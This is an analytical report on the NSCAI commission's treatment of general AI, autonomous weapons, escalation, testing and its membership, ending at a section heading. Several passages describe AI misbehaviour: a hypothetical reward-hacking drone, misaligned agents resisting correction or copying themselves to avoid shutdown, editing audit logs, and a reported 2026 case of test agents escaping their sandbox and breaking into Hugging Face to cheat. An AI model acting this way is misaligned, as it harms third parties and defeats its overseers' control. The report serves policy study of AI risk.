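| Learning without explicit supervised signals | Language models already learned by filling in missing words, with no human labels |
| Carrying skills over to new tasks | Some trained models could do well on a new task with little or no retraining |
| Building up and using common sense | Machines remained "very far from human abilities" |

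The first row weakens the draft's contrast the most, because GPT-3, which the members cited in the same chapter, already learned in much this way. The second difference was shrinking too. The panel thought the transformer, the neural-network design behind these language models, was a promising tool for more general AI because it worked with text, images and even protein structures. But it called the newer methods early steps that had shown promise mostly in restricted settings such as video games, and suggested that machines might never acquire common sense without a closer connection to the physical world. Like the draft, this answer discusses how general AI might arrive but not what could go wrong, an omission also made by people who were not preoccupied with China.

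Security analysts later began to plan for much earlier dates for general AI. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers "in the next few years". One of his five problems was artificial entities with agency of their own, which is close to loss of control. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* advised governments to prepare for possible general AI or superintelligence within five years. Even *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), from the commission's successor body, the Special Competitive Studies Project, treated AGI as a competition that the United States should organize now to win.

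The January forecast could still be right. Taken literally, "decades away" means no earlier than about 2041, and forecasters in 2026 still disagree about whether general AI will come before then. In July 2026 the combined forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032, which would make the draft wrong by at least nine years. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median expert date of 2050 if general AI arrives this century, which would make the draft right. The institute used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

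## What did it say about accidents and loss of control?

The commission wrote much more about AI systems that fail, or that draw countries into a war neither side wanted, than about general AI. Chapter 4 of the final report covers autonomous weapons and the escalation they could cause, and Chapter 7 covers unreliable systems. An appendix on responsible development covers design faults, including badly chosen goals. The commission proposed detailed remedies for accidents and escalation but wrote little about a capable system that works against its own operators, though parts of the appendix come close to discussing this.

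### Four judgments on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person directing each step. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021), the full text of Chapter 4, the members gave four judgments on such weapons:

1. They can comply with the laws of war, provided that engineers design and test them properly and a human commander or operator authorizes their use.
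2. The Pentagon's existing procedures are capable of ensuring that American autonomous weapons are safe, reliable and lawful.
3. There is little evidence that America's competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The commission does not support a global ban.

The laws of war require armies to tell civilians from combatants, and forbid attacks that would kill civilians out of proportion to the military gain. The members thought AI could help soldiers recognize civilians. They cited a study indicating that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualty incidents that American forces caused in Afghanistan. That figure doesn't show that a machine would make fewer such mistakes in the same conditions. The members left it to a human commander to weigh civilian deaths against military gain.

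In the members' view, once a person has authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon may carry out the remaining steps alone. They wanted more frequent approval where the surroundings change quickly. A weapon that spends hours over a city might need new approval several times, while one that spends the same time underwater could continue on its first approval. The members opposed requiring approval for every step, because commanders might respond by using unguided weapons that do more damage to whatever is nearby.

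The members trusted the Pentagon largely because of a 2012 directive. It requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon when development begins and again before troops receive it, and engineers to retest it after changes to how it operates. Military lawyers also advise commanders on the use of force. But in Chapter 7, which NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* summarizes, the members wrote that traditional testing could not give enough assurance about AI and that the government needed "an entirely new type" of testing. The two chapters are compatible if Chapter 4 covers who must approve a weapon and Chapter 7 covers the evidence those officials should have. But an official without adequate test results cannot ensure that a weapon is safe, so the members were too confident in existing procedures.

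The commission's view of competitors rests on uneven evidence. Russia sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria, which supports the claim that it will use weapons before they are ready. For China, the commission cited exports of armed drones, including one that its manufacturer advertises as able to carry out lethal strikes autonomously. An advertisement is weak evidence of what a weapon can do, and even weaker evidence of how the Chinese military tests its own weapons. The commission also noted that neither country had published anything like the 2012 directive. That shows secrecy, as the commission acknowledged when it wrote that the two countries' procedures were secret "if they exist at all".

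### How automated systems could start a war

The members thought autonomous weapons could bring military and even humanitarian benefits, but that their unchecked use around the world risked unintended escalation. They thought this could happen if a system failed to work as intended, if systems interacted on the battlefield in complicated ways that nobody had tested, or if machines or people misread a signal. They also thought automation speeds up fighting, which leaves less time to calm a crisis.

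All of these could happen together. Suppose two rival countries face each other across a strait, and each has given software control of its coastal radars, drones and interceptor missiles. The northern country's system mistakes a flock of birds for a low-flying drone and switches on its targeting radar. The southern system has learned from past exercises that a targeting radar usually means a missile launch is coming, so within two seconds it sends up 40 drones to save them from a strike on their base. The northern system classifies the drones as an attack and launches interceptors. Some of them cross the middle of the strait, and the southern system fires at the radar guiding them. Neither government ordered the fight, which began less than a minute ago, and the officers on duty must now work out who started it.

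The mistake about the birds was the only malfunction. Better domestic testing might have caught it, but neither country could have tested how the two systems would behave together, because rivals do not share military software.

*Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), by the research and advocacy groups GCRI, FLI and CHAI, warned the commission about "flash wars", sudden conflicts that automated systems might set off by reacting to each other. As evidence, it cited a RAND Corporation war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. A war game can show that a chain of events is plausible, but it provides little evidence of how likely the chain is, because the designers decide what the machines can do.

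The members' most specific remedy was the "automated escalation tripwire", a point at which a system has to stop until a person approves its next move. In the example, a tripwire before any missile launch would have halted the northern system once it detected the drones. An officer could then have rechecked the radar picture or called the other side. The members also suggested an agreement on autonomous incidents, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It might set rules for how each country's unmanned ships and aircraft should behave near the other's, so that fewer of their movements would look like an attack.

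A tripwire slows down the country that uses it. If the southern drones really had been attacking, the northern country would have lost time it badly needed. Each government would therefore want to know that the other had installed the same tripwire, and the members accepted that there was no technical way to check.

They made five recommendations.

| Recommendation | Danger | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
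| State that only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and ask Russia and China to do the same | A machine launches a nuclear weapon | Nobody can verify the promise |
| Discuss AI in existing security talks with Russia, and start similar talks with China | Inadvertent escalation | China had resisted such talks for nearly a decade |
| Agree with allies on standards for developing, testing and using autonomous weapons | Badly designed or misused weapons behave unpredictably | The standards would not bind rivals |
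| Research ways to verify arms control agreements on AI | Countries cannot tell whether others comply | Inspection could reveal military secrets |
| Research ways to stop autonomous weapons from spreading | Terrorists and other groups obtain them | People can build crude versions from commercial parts |

For verification, the members suggested that weapons might keep unforgeable records of their operation. If one country suspected another of cheating, inspectors could check a sample of the records without seeing the rest of the software. The members offered this as an idea for research and did not claim that anyone had made it work.

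Chapter 4 is the only one of the 16 chapters without a separate action plan. The commission explained that the subject was important enough to put the details in the chapter itself. It named departments to do the work, mainly Defense, State and Energy, but gave no budget for any of the five recommendations. The research on verification and proliferation would have needed one, and the commission had put dollar figures on its plans for chips and for AI research in general.

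### Who may launch a nuclear weapon?

American policy already required the president's explicit authorization for any use of nuclear weapons. The members wanted the United States to state publicly that no machine could make that decision, and to say so again in its next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic account of nuclear policy. They thought this would reduce other countries' fear of a surprise strike directed by AI. If Russia and China refused to make the same promise, the members wanted the United States to lead an international campaign to condemn them. They had some reason to doubt both countries. Public reports indicated that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorization, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that their country would make such a commitment.

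The members argued that the promise might make the world more stable even though nobody could check it. They assumed that governments would have less reason to automate their nuclear forces if they felt confident that others were not doing so. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which both sides are better off if both hold back, and each will hold back if it expects the other to. A public promise can help create that expectation. The members compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, so a promise that nobody can enforce changes nothing.

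The argument fails if a government wants automation for its own reasons. The members conceded in an endnote that some leaders might trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order, and that a political agreement would probably not change those leaders' minds.

The promise also covers only the final decision. In another endnote, the members supported using AI for early warning and for combining data from several sensors, which could help remove false alarms. But a president with a few minutes to decide would depend heavily on the warning system, and could give the order because of an error it made.

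The United States and China later moved toward what the commission had proposed. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House account, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the promise the commission proposed, this was a political statement with no means of verification, and Russia did not join it.

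### The argument over a ban

Countries had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, without agreeing on a definition. The commission's members thought it might be impossible to write a clear treaty that didn't also restrict weapons the United States already had. They also thought nobody could enforce it. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on its software, so inspectors would need access to the code at short notice, and few governments would reveal that code to a rival.

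The members also objected to a treaty because they expected Russia and China to make empty commitments, while the United States and its democratic allies would feel bound by theirs. If some allies joined a treaty and the United States did not, they would also find it harder to fight together. The members left room for other agreements, including future rules on specific types of weapon if countries could verify compliance.

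Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, contrasted the January draft of this argument with the view of human-rights and arms-control advocates, who warn that nobody can trust fully autonomous weapons to comply with the laws of war. The two sides disagree mainly about whether engineers can meet the first judgment's condition that the weapons be properly designed and tested. If they can, some autonomous weapons might spare civilians whom human soldiers would have killed by mistake, and a ban would put those civilians at risk. If software cannot reliably recognize a wounded or surrendering soldier, the condition is never met, and the first judgment does not permit the use of any of these weapons.

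The members' objection about definitions is weaker than it looks. They praised the Pentagon's 2012 directive partly because it provides "important definitions" for autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon can define these weapons well enough to regulate its own, diplomats have at least a starting point. Governments may have failed to agree on a definition by 2021 as much because some of them wanted the weapons as because the wording was difficult.

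The commission's objection about verification also fits badly with its nuclear proposal, which recommended asking Russia and China to promise to leave nuclear decisions to people, though nobody could check that they did. The difference is that the United States already had this policy, while a ban on autonomous weapons would make it give up weapons it wanted. This position is coherent, but it depends more on the military value of the weapons, and on the members' distrust of Russia and China, than on verification.

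Supporters of weapons bans often answer that a treaty can discredit a weapon even among governments that refuse to sign. They point to the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. The comparison is limited because an army can give up mines without losing much against a major enemy, whereas the commission's members expected autonomy to become central to fighting one.

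Some critics asked the commission for less than an endorsement of a ban. GCRI, FLI and CHAI wanted the president to issue guidance on how the United States would limit the spread of autonomous weapons and their effect on nuclear stability. They also wanted the State Department to study possible international rules, including a prohibition. The groups suggested that the commission's members publish separate views if they could not agree. The final report instead gives a single position for the whole commission.

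The two camps were much closer on escalation. Klare reported that the commission had taken up, in some form, all the proposals that arms-control experts made to its representatives in November 2020, including tripwires, human control over nuclear weapons, and talks with Russia and China.

### What is justified confidence?

Chapter 7 covers AI systems that do their jobs badly, whether or not they are armed. The members took the term "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a system. People need such grounds before they depend on a system, and stronger ones the more they depend on it. A few weeks of trials might be enough for a program that plans delivery routes for spare parts, because a bad route wastes only time and fuel. A program that decides whether an approaching aircraft is a bomber or an airliner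 needs far more evidence.

The members left officials to decide in each case how much confidence is enough, instead of defining the term by a fixed threshold. They wanted those officials to understand the risks and alternatives when deciding. They also observed that people trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others, so an operator's feeling of confidence is a poor guide to whether a system deserves it.

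According to NSCAI, AI systems that classify or recognize things are often brittle near the limits of their abilities, and engineers have trouble knowing those limits in advance. For example, developers won't discover that a vision program fails in snow if they never think to test it there. Attackers can also look for these limits and exploit them.

Combining systems makes the problem worse, because testing each system separately would miss faults that arise only when one passes bad information to another. An agency with 10 AI systems has 45 possible pairs to test, and one with 50 has 1,225, not counting groups of three or more.

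The members' main proposals for Chapter 7 were these:

- The Pentagon should test AI continuously, make testing tools available to more of its staff, and build or update test ranges that combine real equipment with simulation.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement, should publish standards, metrics and tools for judging AI models and their data, and keep them up to date.
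- The government should spend more on research into making AI secure, robust and easier to interpret.
- Engineers should design systems to limit the damage from a failure, with parts that check the data they receive and pass on, and monitors that watch for anything unusual.
- Each armed service and major security agency should appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI.
- Agencies should audit their systems, review the riskiest ones separately and give people a way to raise concerns about irresponsible development.

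Teams of specialists might also label each system with the narrow task its makers had designed and tested it for. A label would warn a commander that nobody had tested a harbor-surveillance program in the open ocean, though it would not stop the commander from using it there. The members wanted agencies to retest a system whenever they used it in a new setting.

These proposals are sensible, but much of the work was still undone years later. A National Academies study on testing AI for the Air Force quoted the commission on justified confidence and described the service's adoption of AI so far as slow and limited. In its advice on Pentagon testing, CNAS (2025) was still pointing out that good technical scores may not predict how well a system works in real operations. It wanted testers to keep revising their measures as missions changed.

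### Badly chosen goals

The members came closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers in the appendix on responsible development, which they first published as part of their July 2020 recommendations. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) explained in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* that an updated version became an appendix to the final report, and that its ideas had been instrumental in developing Chapter 7. The details and quotations below come from the July 2020 text, NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

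The members separated intentional failures, which an attacker causes, from unintentional ones. An attacker might add false examples to a system's training data or tamper with a model before a government office downloads it. The unintentional failures include *distributional shift*, in which a system encounters conditions unlike those in its tests, and *reward hacking*, in which it earns the reward its developers specified without doing what they wanted.

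Suppose developers want a scouting drone to fly close to the enemy without being noticed, so they train it by giving it a point for every minute in which no enemy radar detects it. The drone learns to circle above its own base, where there are no enemy radars, and earns a perfect score without seeing anything useful. The software works as written, but the developers chose the wrong reward, and making the drone more capable would not correct that mistake.

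The members also warned that poorly specified objectives could lead to costly and unexpected results, and compared them to the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. In the fable, an apprentice enchants a broom to carry water but does not know the spell to stop it. He splits it with an axe, and both halves go on carrying water. The fable illustrates a badly specified goal well, since the apprentice asked for water without saying how much. It also illustrates loss of control, because he cannot stop the broom once he sees the mistake, but the members used it only to make the point about objectives.

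The commission advised agencies to write down how a system's goals and trade-offs reflect American values, and to "set limits on disallowed outcomes". Teams of testers should try to make systems fail by attacking them and running them in a wide range of realistic conditions. Operators should watch for new behavior when people connect systems in ways the developers had not expected. It also called for research on how to "explore, predict, and control" the behavior of individual systems, so that combining them would not have unexpected bad effects.

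This is safety research in an ordinary sense, and it overlaps with what outside specialists wanted. GCRI, FLI and CHAI warned the commission about mismatches between an AI system's objectives and human goals in places such as power grids and nuclear command networks. They asked for federal money to make safety and ethics central to the country's new AI research institutes, and for rewards within the Pentagon for people who put safety ahead of speed. They also wanted intelligence forecasters to pay particular attention to artificial general intelligence because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty". The commission's members had already published their own warning about badly specified objectives two months earlier.

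### Where does loss of control appear?

The phrase "loss of control" appears in Chapter 4, in the recommendation on stopping the spread of autonomous weapons. NSCAI proposed research on features that would prevent unauthorized people from using or reprogramming a weapon. The United States might share these features with Russia and China to prevent the "proliferation or loss of control" of certain weapons. The phrase here refers to a weapon falling into the wrong hands. It does not describe a machine that resists its operators, nor did it in the Danzig paper NSCAI cited in 2019.

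An endnote to the recommendation comes closer to discussing loss of control. The members recalled that in the 1970s the United States had shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authority. They were unsure whether there was an AI equivalent that would reduce the risk of "unauthorized or accidental escalation by an AI system" without also making the system a much better weapon. In this case the AI system itself, rather than a thief, would take the unauthorized step. But such locks work because a warhead cannot try to get around them, and the members did not discuss the possibility that an AI system might try.

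A critic could read the whole report as saying that testing, human authorization and restraint by rivals can manage AI's dangers, and conclude that the commission never considered a capable system working against its operators. Chapter 4 fits this reading well. In it, the commission relied on testing and authorization to keep American weapons safe, and hoped that talks, promises and verification would restrain everyone else.

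The appendix fits this reading less well. In it, the members described systems that pursue the wrong goal and warned against "unjustified reliance on humans in the loop as failsafe mechanisms". They also called briefly, in the introductory chapter of the final report, for keeping advanced AI aligned with human values. The reading is therefore slightly unfair about the diagnosis, though right about the remedies. The members knew that a system could have the wrong goal, but did not ask what a capable system would do when someone tried to change that goal.

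That question matters because, according to CNAS (2026), an unreliable system may correct its own mistakes, whereas a misaligned one may take a long series of steps toward the wrong objective and resist correction. The difference may not show until people use the system in the real world, because until then the intended and learned goals may lead to the same behavior.

Each of the commission's three remedies would be less effective against such a system. The software agent that copies itself to avoid a shutdown could pass its tests. Human authorization helps only if the agent asks for permission and describes its plans truthfully. Restraint by China or Russia would help with an agent in an American laboratory only if less pressure from abroad gave the laboratory more time for safety work.

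The members could reasonably point out that no army in 2021 had a system that could behave like this agent, while drones and missile defenses that could misread a radar signal already existed. Some of their proposals would also help with a misaligned system, especially continuous monitoring, detailed records and limits on what a system may do. But those safeguards would need to be stronger than the ones that catch ordinary faults, because an audit log, for example, is much less reliable evidence about a program that can edit it.

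### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills left their isolated test environment, reached the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one had told them to do it. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) said this was the first publicly known incident of its kind and that the models had done it to cheat on the test. It predicted more such incidents, because AI's capabilities were growing faster than people's ability to control them reliably, and said that failures by more capable models would do far more damage.

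The break-in was an accident in the broad sense, since the agents behaved in a way their makers had not intended. It also resembles the reward hacking that the commission's members described in 2020, because the agents cheated to get a good result instead of doing the task OpenAI had set. It was not inadvertent escalation, because no governments were fighting and none thought the intrusion was an attack by another government.

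Whether the attack was a loss of control depends on how much weight one gives to the operators' ability to stop it. The agents pursued an aim that OpenAI did not want and got past the barriers meant to contain them. But according to CNAS, people detected the attack and repaired the damage, so the loss of control was temporary. Breaking out of a test to cheat on it is also different from resisting a shutdown.

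The incident most directly challenges the commission's reliance on testing. The commission expected tests to reveal dangerous behavior before a system could do harm, but here the harm happened during a test. In the summary of Chapter 7, the commission warned that adding monitors and sensors to an AI system could give foreign spies or saboteurs access to it, but did not mention the need to keep a system from escaping during testing.

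## Who sat on the commission, and who wrote its report?

The commission's 15 members ran technology companies, invested in them, did research on AI or had held senior government posts. A full-time staff turned their discussions into drafts, with help from nearly 60 outside contributors, some from think tanks. Jason Matheny, Eric Horvitz and Eric Schmidt knew the argument for catastrophic AI risk before they joined, though Horvitz and Schmidt had publicly played down the risk.

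### The 15 members

The positions below come from a list that NSCAI prepared in early 2019. NSCAI later published which politician chose each member, except for Kenneth Ford. According to Inside Defense, Senator Bill Nelson chose Ford.

| Group | Member | Post in early 2019 | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology executives | Eric Schmidt (chair) | Technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company | Rep. Mac Thornberry (R) |
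| | Safra Catz | Chief executive of Oracle | Rep. Devin Nunes (R) |
| | Andy Jassy | Chief executive of Amazon Web Services | Rep. Greg Walden (R) |
| | Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI | Defense Secretary James Mattis |
| Investors | Chris Darby | Chief executive of In-Q-Tel | Sen. Mark Warner (D) |
| | Gilman Louie | Partner at Alsop Louie Partners | Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross |
| Researchers | Steve Chien | Head of the AI group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Rep. Adam Schiff (D) |
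| | Kenneth Ford | Chief executive of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Sen. Bill Nelson (D) |
| | José-Marie Griffiths | President of Dakota State University | Sen. John Thune (R) |
| | Eric Horvitz | Director of Microsoft Research Labs | Rep. Adam Smith (D) |
| | William Mark | Head of computing sciences at SRI International | Defense Secretary James Mattis |
| | Jason Matheny | Director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Sen. Richard Burr (R) |
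| Former officials | Robert Work (vice chair) | Senior counselor at the Center for a New American Security | Sen. Jack Reed (D) |
| | Mignon Clyburn | Fellow at the Open Society Foundation | Rep. Frank Pallone (D) |
| | Katharina McFarland | Consultant at Cypress International | Sen. Jim Inhofe (R) |

The groups overlap. Horvitz was a researcher, but he worked for Microsoft. Darby ran In-Q-Tel, a fund that invests in technology for the intelligence agencies, and Louie had been its first chief executive. Matheny had directed IARPA, which funds advanced research for the same agencies.

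Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) noted that Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services had people on the commission, and questioned whose values the report represented. Horvitz replied that the members had also consulted academics and civil-society groups.

The members knew AI well enough that they did not need the staff to explain what it could do. Chien, Ford, Horvitz, Mark and Moore had spent much of their careers on AI research, and Horvitz was a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society.

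### From meetings to text

At their first meeting, in March 2019, the members agreed to form working groups, each with three members, two permanent staff and an outside expert. The minutes are in *Orientation* (Gable, 2020), a collection of papers that begins with emails from Michael Gable, the chief of staff. Members who could not attend a full meeting could send a non-voting stand-in. The minutes list four further themes for the commission's work: what China was doing, the challenge of making Americans "AI optimists", links between AI and fields such as synthetic biology, and the use of AI to make society fairer.

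Status reports that the staff filed with NSCAI's *US vs China in AI Research* (2020) show who sat in each of the four working groups:

- **Research:** Moore, Schmidt and Horvitz.
- **National security applications:** Catz, Ford, McFarland, Jassy and Chien.
- **Workforce:** Griffiths, Work, Mark and Clyburn.
- **International competition and cooperation:** Matheny, Darby and Louie.

According to NSCAI's *Plenary Session #2, May 20, 2019* (2020), the members assigned the question of lethal autonomous weapons to the national security applications group. That group, which included the heads of Oracle and Amazon Web Services, was therefore the first to take up the subject of Chapter 4. Matheny and Griffiths also supported a separate project on the responsible use of AI.

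The records are clearest on how the commission produced its interim report of November 2019. Each working group's staff first wrote a research memo on what the group had learned. In August, the executive director, Yll Bajraktari, asked the members to comment on these memos and on a shared document of "framework beliefs". In September, the staff of at least one group worked with a "writing team" to turn its memo into part of the report. They planned to send the members a draft by 27 September and hear comments in a call the following week.

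The staff therefore wrote the first version, and the members decided what to keep. After one meeting, the workforce group's staff agreed to revise their memo to highlight "areas of commissioner consensus". This was a practical way to get 15 busy people to agree on a text, but it favored points most of them already accepted. A member with an unusual worry would have had to persuade colleagues from other groups to get it into the report.

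Some views that members expressed in a meeting later appeared in print. According to NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research* (2020), which also contains notes from other groups, Catz, McFarland, Jassy and Chien met on 9 September 2019 and concluded that the government had to adopt AI faster, with a "renewed sense of urgency". They thought the government should adopt a system once the system could respond faster than a person and just as accurately, provided it was reliable and safe enough. They also criticized the "risk-averse culture" of military purchasing. The same urgency appeared two months later in the interim report's second principle.

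The final report was probably produced in much the same way, though the members had already approved many of its proposals in batches. In July 2020 they unanimously approved 35 recommendations, Defense Daily reported. They unanimously approved the final report on 1 March 2021, according to a commission press release in Datanami (2021). Horvitz told the meeting that he had not helped develop recommendations on the government's relations with the private sector, to avoid an actual or apparent conflict of interest.

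The public saw little of this process. EPIC complained that the commission held no public meetings in its first year, and a judge later ordered it to open its meetings. NSCAI's *Preface* reports five public sessions totaling about 15 hours. The final report runs to more than 740 pages, so the members must have settled most of it outside those sessions.

### Did think tanks write the report?

NSCAI's full *Staff List* suggests a fairly ordinary division of labor between the commission and its outside contributors. At the end of the list, the commission thanked those contributors, "whose hard work resulted in this product", which on its own could mean that outsiders wrote the report.

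| Part of the list | People |
|---|---|
| Executive staff, legislative affairs and senior advisers | 9 |
| Research and analysis | 29 |
| Operations and legal | 6 |
| Interns | 23 |
| Outside contributors | 59 |

The 29 people in research and analysis were enough to write a long report, especially over two years. They include an Army lieutenant colonel, a Navy captain and an Air Force colonel. Bajraktari thanked government agencies for lending the commission civilian and military staff, but the list doesn't show which civilians were on loan and which the commission hired itself. An earlier count, from 3 September 2019, recorded 17 direct hires, 11 people on loan from agencies and one intern. The office could also call on 15 outside experts it had appointed as special government employees, a legal status for temporary advisers.

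Seven of the better-known outside contributors were scholars of war, technology or China.

| Contributor | Main employer around 2020 | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Scharre | Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | *Army of None*, a 2018 book on autonomous weapons |
| Elsa Kania | CNAS, while studying for a doctorate at Harvard | *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 report on Chinese military AI |
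| Michael Horowitz | University of Pennsylvania | AI and the balance of military power |
| Andrew Imbrie | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Cooperation on AI among American allies |
| Jeffrey Ding | Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford | *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a 2018 report on Chinese policy |
| Heather Roff | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory | The ethics of autonomous weapons |
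| Amy Zegart | Stanford University | Intelligence agencies and new technology |

Only Scharre, Kania and Imbrie worked mainly for policy think tanks, and Matheny directed Imbrie's. Many other contributors came from government or business. Jack Shanahan ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center when he briefed the members in March 2019. Raj Shah had run the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office and Brendan McCord was president of the company Tulco Labs, according to a May 2019 agenda released by NSCAI (2020). Christopher Kirchhoff worked for Schmidt Futures, the chair's philanthropic venture, and advised the members on how earlier commissions had succeeded.

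Among think tanks, the evidence of influence is strongest for CNAS. Work had been its chief executive and still held a post there when the commission began. CNAS briefed Matheny's working group in May 2019, and the commission's staff consulted it, along with RAND, Brookings and many others. An index of records that NSCAI (2020) withheld from EPIC lists a 50-page draft, dated 11 September 2019, of *The American AI Century*, a CNAS plan for keeping the United States ahead in AI. CNAS did not publish the plan until December. The commission therefore had the draft while writing its interim report, but this does not show that anyone copied from it.

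Chapter 4's proposal for an agreement on autonomous incidents is a closer match. Horowitz and Scharre had proposed the same agreement, also modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in a January 2021 CNAS paper, *AI and International Stability*. Both men also contributed to the report, so they may well have brought the idea with them. They could also have developed it while working with the staff, and the comparison with 1972 is a natural one for anyone who studies naval crises.

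There is direct evidence that a commissioner and the commission's own staff wrote the appendix on responsible development, the part of the report closest to AI safety. The commissioner, Horvitz, wrote a 2021 paper about the appendix with Jessica Young, Rama Elluru and Charles Howell, who are all on the staff list under research and analysis. Think tanks supplied briefings, research and probably some proposals, but the evidence does not support the claim that they wrote the report.

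### Who knew the argument for catastrophic risk?

Matheny had the clearest background in the subject. The commission's staff wrote in a December 2018 biography that he had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, "where his work focused on existential risks". An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, directed the institute.

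Matheny had argued in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, a 2007 paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, that even a very small reduction in the chance of extinction could be worth a great deal, because it protects everyone who might live in the future as well as everyone alive now. Suppose a program lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Among eight billion living people, that saves 8,000 lives on average. If a trillion more people could live in the future, it saves another million. The paper's worked example was defense against asteroids, but the reasoning applies to any threat of extinction. It would justify spending to reduce the risk from general AI even for someone who thought disaster very unlikely.

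*Commissioner Bios*, an appendix to NSCAI's final report, describes Matheny's time at the institute only as work at "Oxford University". This may not be significant, since the entry shortened most of his earlier jobs in the same way. But someone who knew him only from the report would not have learned that he had studied human extinction.

By 2019 Matheny was the founding director of CSET, a new research center on technology and security at Georgetown University. Its main early funder was Open Philanthropy, whose head had written the 2016 essay on transformative AI. On the commission, however, Matheny chaired the group on international competition and cooperation. The group's objective was to identify non-military steps to preserve the US advantage in AI and opportunities for American-led cooperation.

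Horvitz had worked on the question for longer. As president of the AAAI, he set up a panel in 2008 to study AI's long-term future. Most participants doubted that AI would suddenly become far more intelligent than people, or that people would lose control of it on a large scale, but they wanted more research on how to predict and check the behavior of complex systems. In 2014, in the paper that launched Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, Horvitz listed loss of control among the topics for the study and asked whether superintelligent systems could one day threaten humanity. He told the BBC in January 2015 that he did not think people would lose control of AI.

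His position resembles that of the appendix he helped write for the commission, in that both treat careful engineering as the remedy. A researcher who thinks loss of control is unlikely but takes the dangers of badly designed systems seriously might well write the passages on reward hacking and poorly specified objectives and not mention machines that resist correction.

Schmidt had also addressed the subject in a 2016 Fortune essay, "Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence", written with Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars. They accepted that doomsday scenarios deserved thought and mentioned research on ensuring that people can interrupt an AI system, which bears directly on loss of control. But they stressed that the AI of the day did well only at narrow tasks and urged people to get to work instead of panicking. In May 2018, Schmidt said that Elon Musk, who had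 called AI a danger to civilization, was "exactly wrong".

Other members doubted general AI or did not see it as a sensible goal. In a 1995 paper with Patrick Hayes, *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Ford argued that AI researchers should stop trying to build machines that pass for people. He thought machines could be useful without imitating human minds, much as aircraft fly without imitating birds, so his institute worked on technology that extends human abilities. His objection was about what researchers should try to build, and it would not protect anyone if a company built a dangerous general system anyway. Moore said in late 2018 that AI was still very stupid outside the particular tasks it did well and could not manage general reasoning, but he was describing the systems of that time and did not rule out general AI later.

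Some of the outside contributors knew the argument too. Ding worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Scharre and Roff co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report with 26 authors from that institute, OpenAI and other organizations. The report was about people who misuse AI, however, and left out systems that escape control.

The commission also met Stuart Russell, one of the best-known advocates of research on controlling AI and the founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He was on the agenda for a meeting in Santa Clara, California, on 7 May 2019, as was someone from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity whose wider movement includes many people worried about extinction from AI. But the session was about how the Pentagon should cooperate with companies and non-profit groups, and the questions on the agenda do not mention AI risk. Clyburn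 and Chien were the only commissioners due to attend. Matheny was chairing his own group's meeting that day, on how China was pursuing its AI goals.

The commission's files also contain a summary of outside comments, which NSCAI (2020) released to EPIC. It includes a demand for an obligation to terminate any AI system that people can no longer control. The wording is close to that of the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, a statement that EPIC and other civil-society groups had promoted since 2018.

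None of this shows that anyone argued for a chapter on general AI. The government redacted much of the working groups' discussions and decisions before releasing their papers, so Matheny or Horvitz may have raised the subject in private and lost the argument. Neither man voted against the report in March 2021, whatever objections he may still have had.

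## Did the members' business interests shape the recommendations?

The commission urged the government to buy more AI, and several of its members ran or held senior jobs at companies that sell it, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Schmidt also invested in AI companies while he was chair. These interests fit the commission's demands for more spending and faster purchasing, but they explain its treatment of general AI much less well. The records the government has released do not prove that any member changed the text for money.

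### What the members stood to gain

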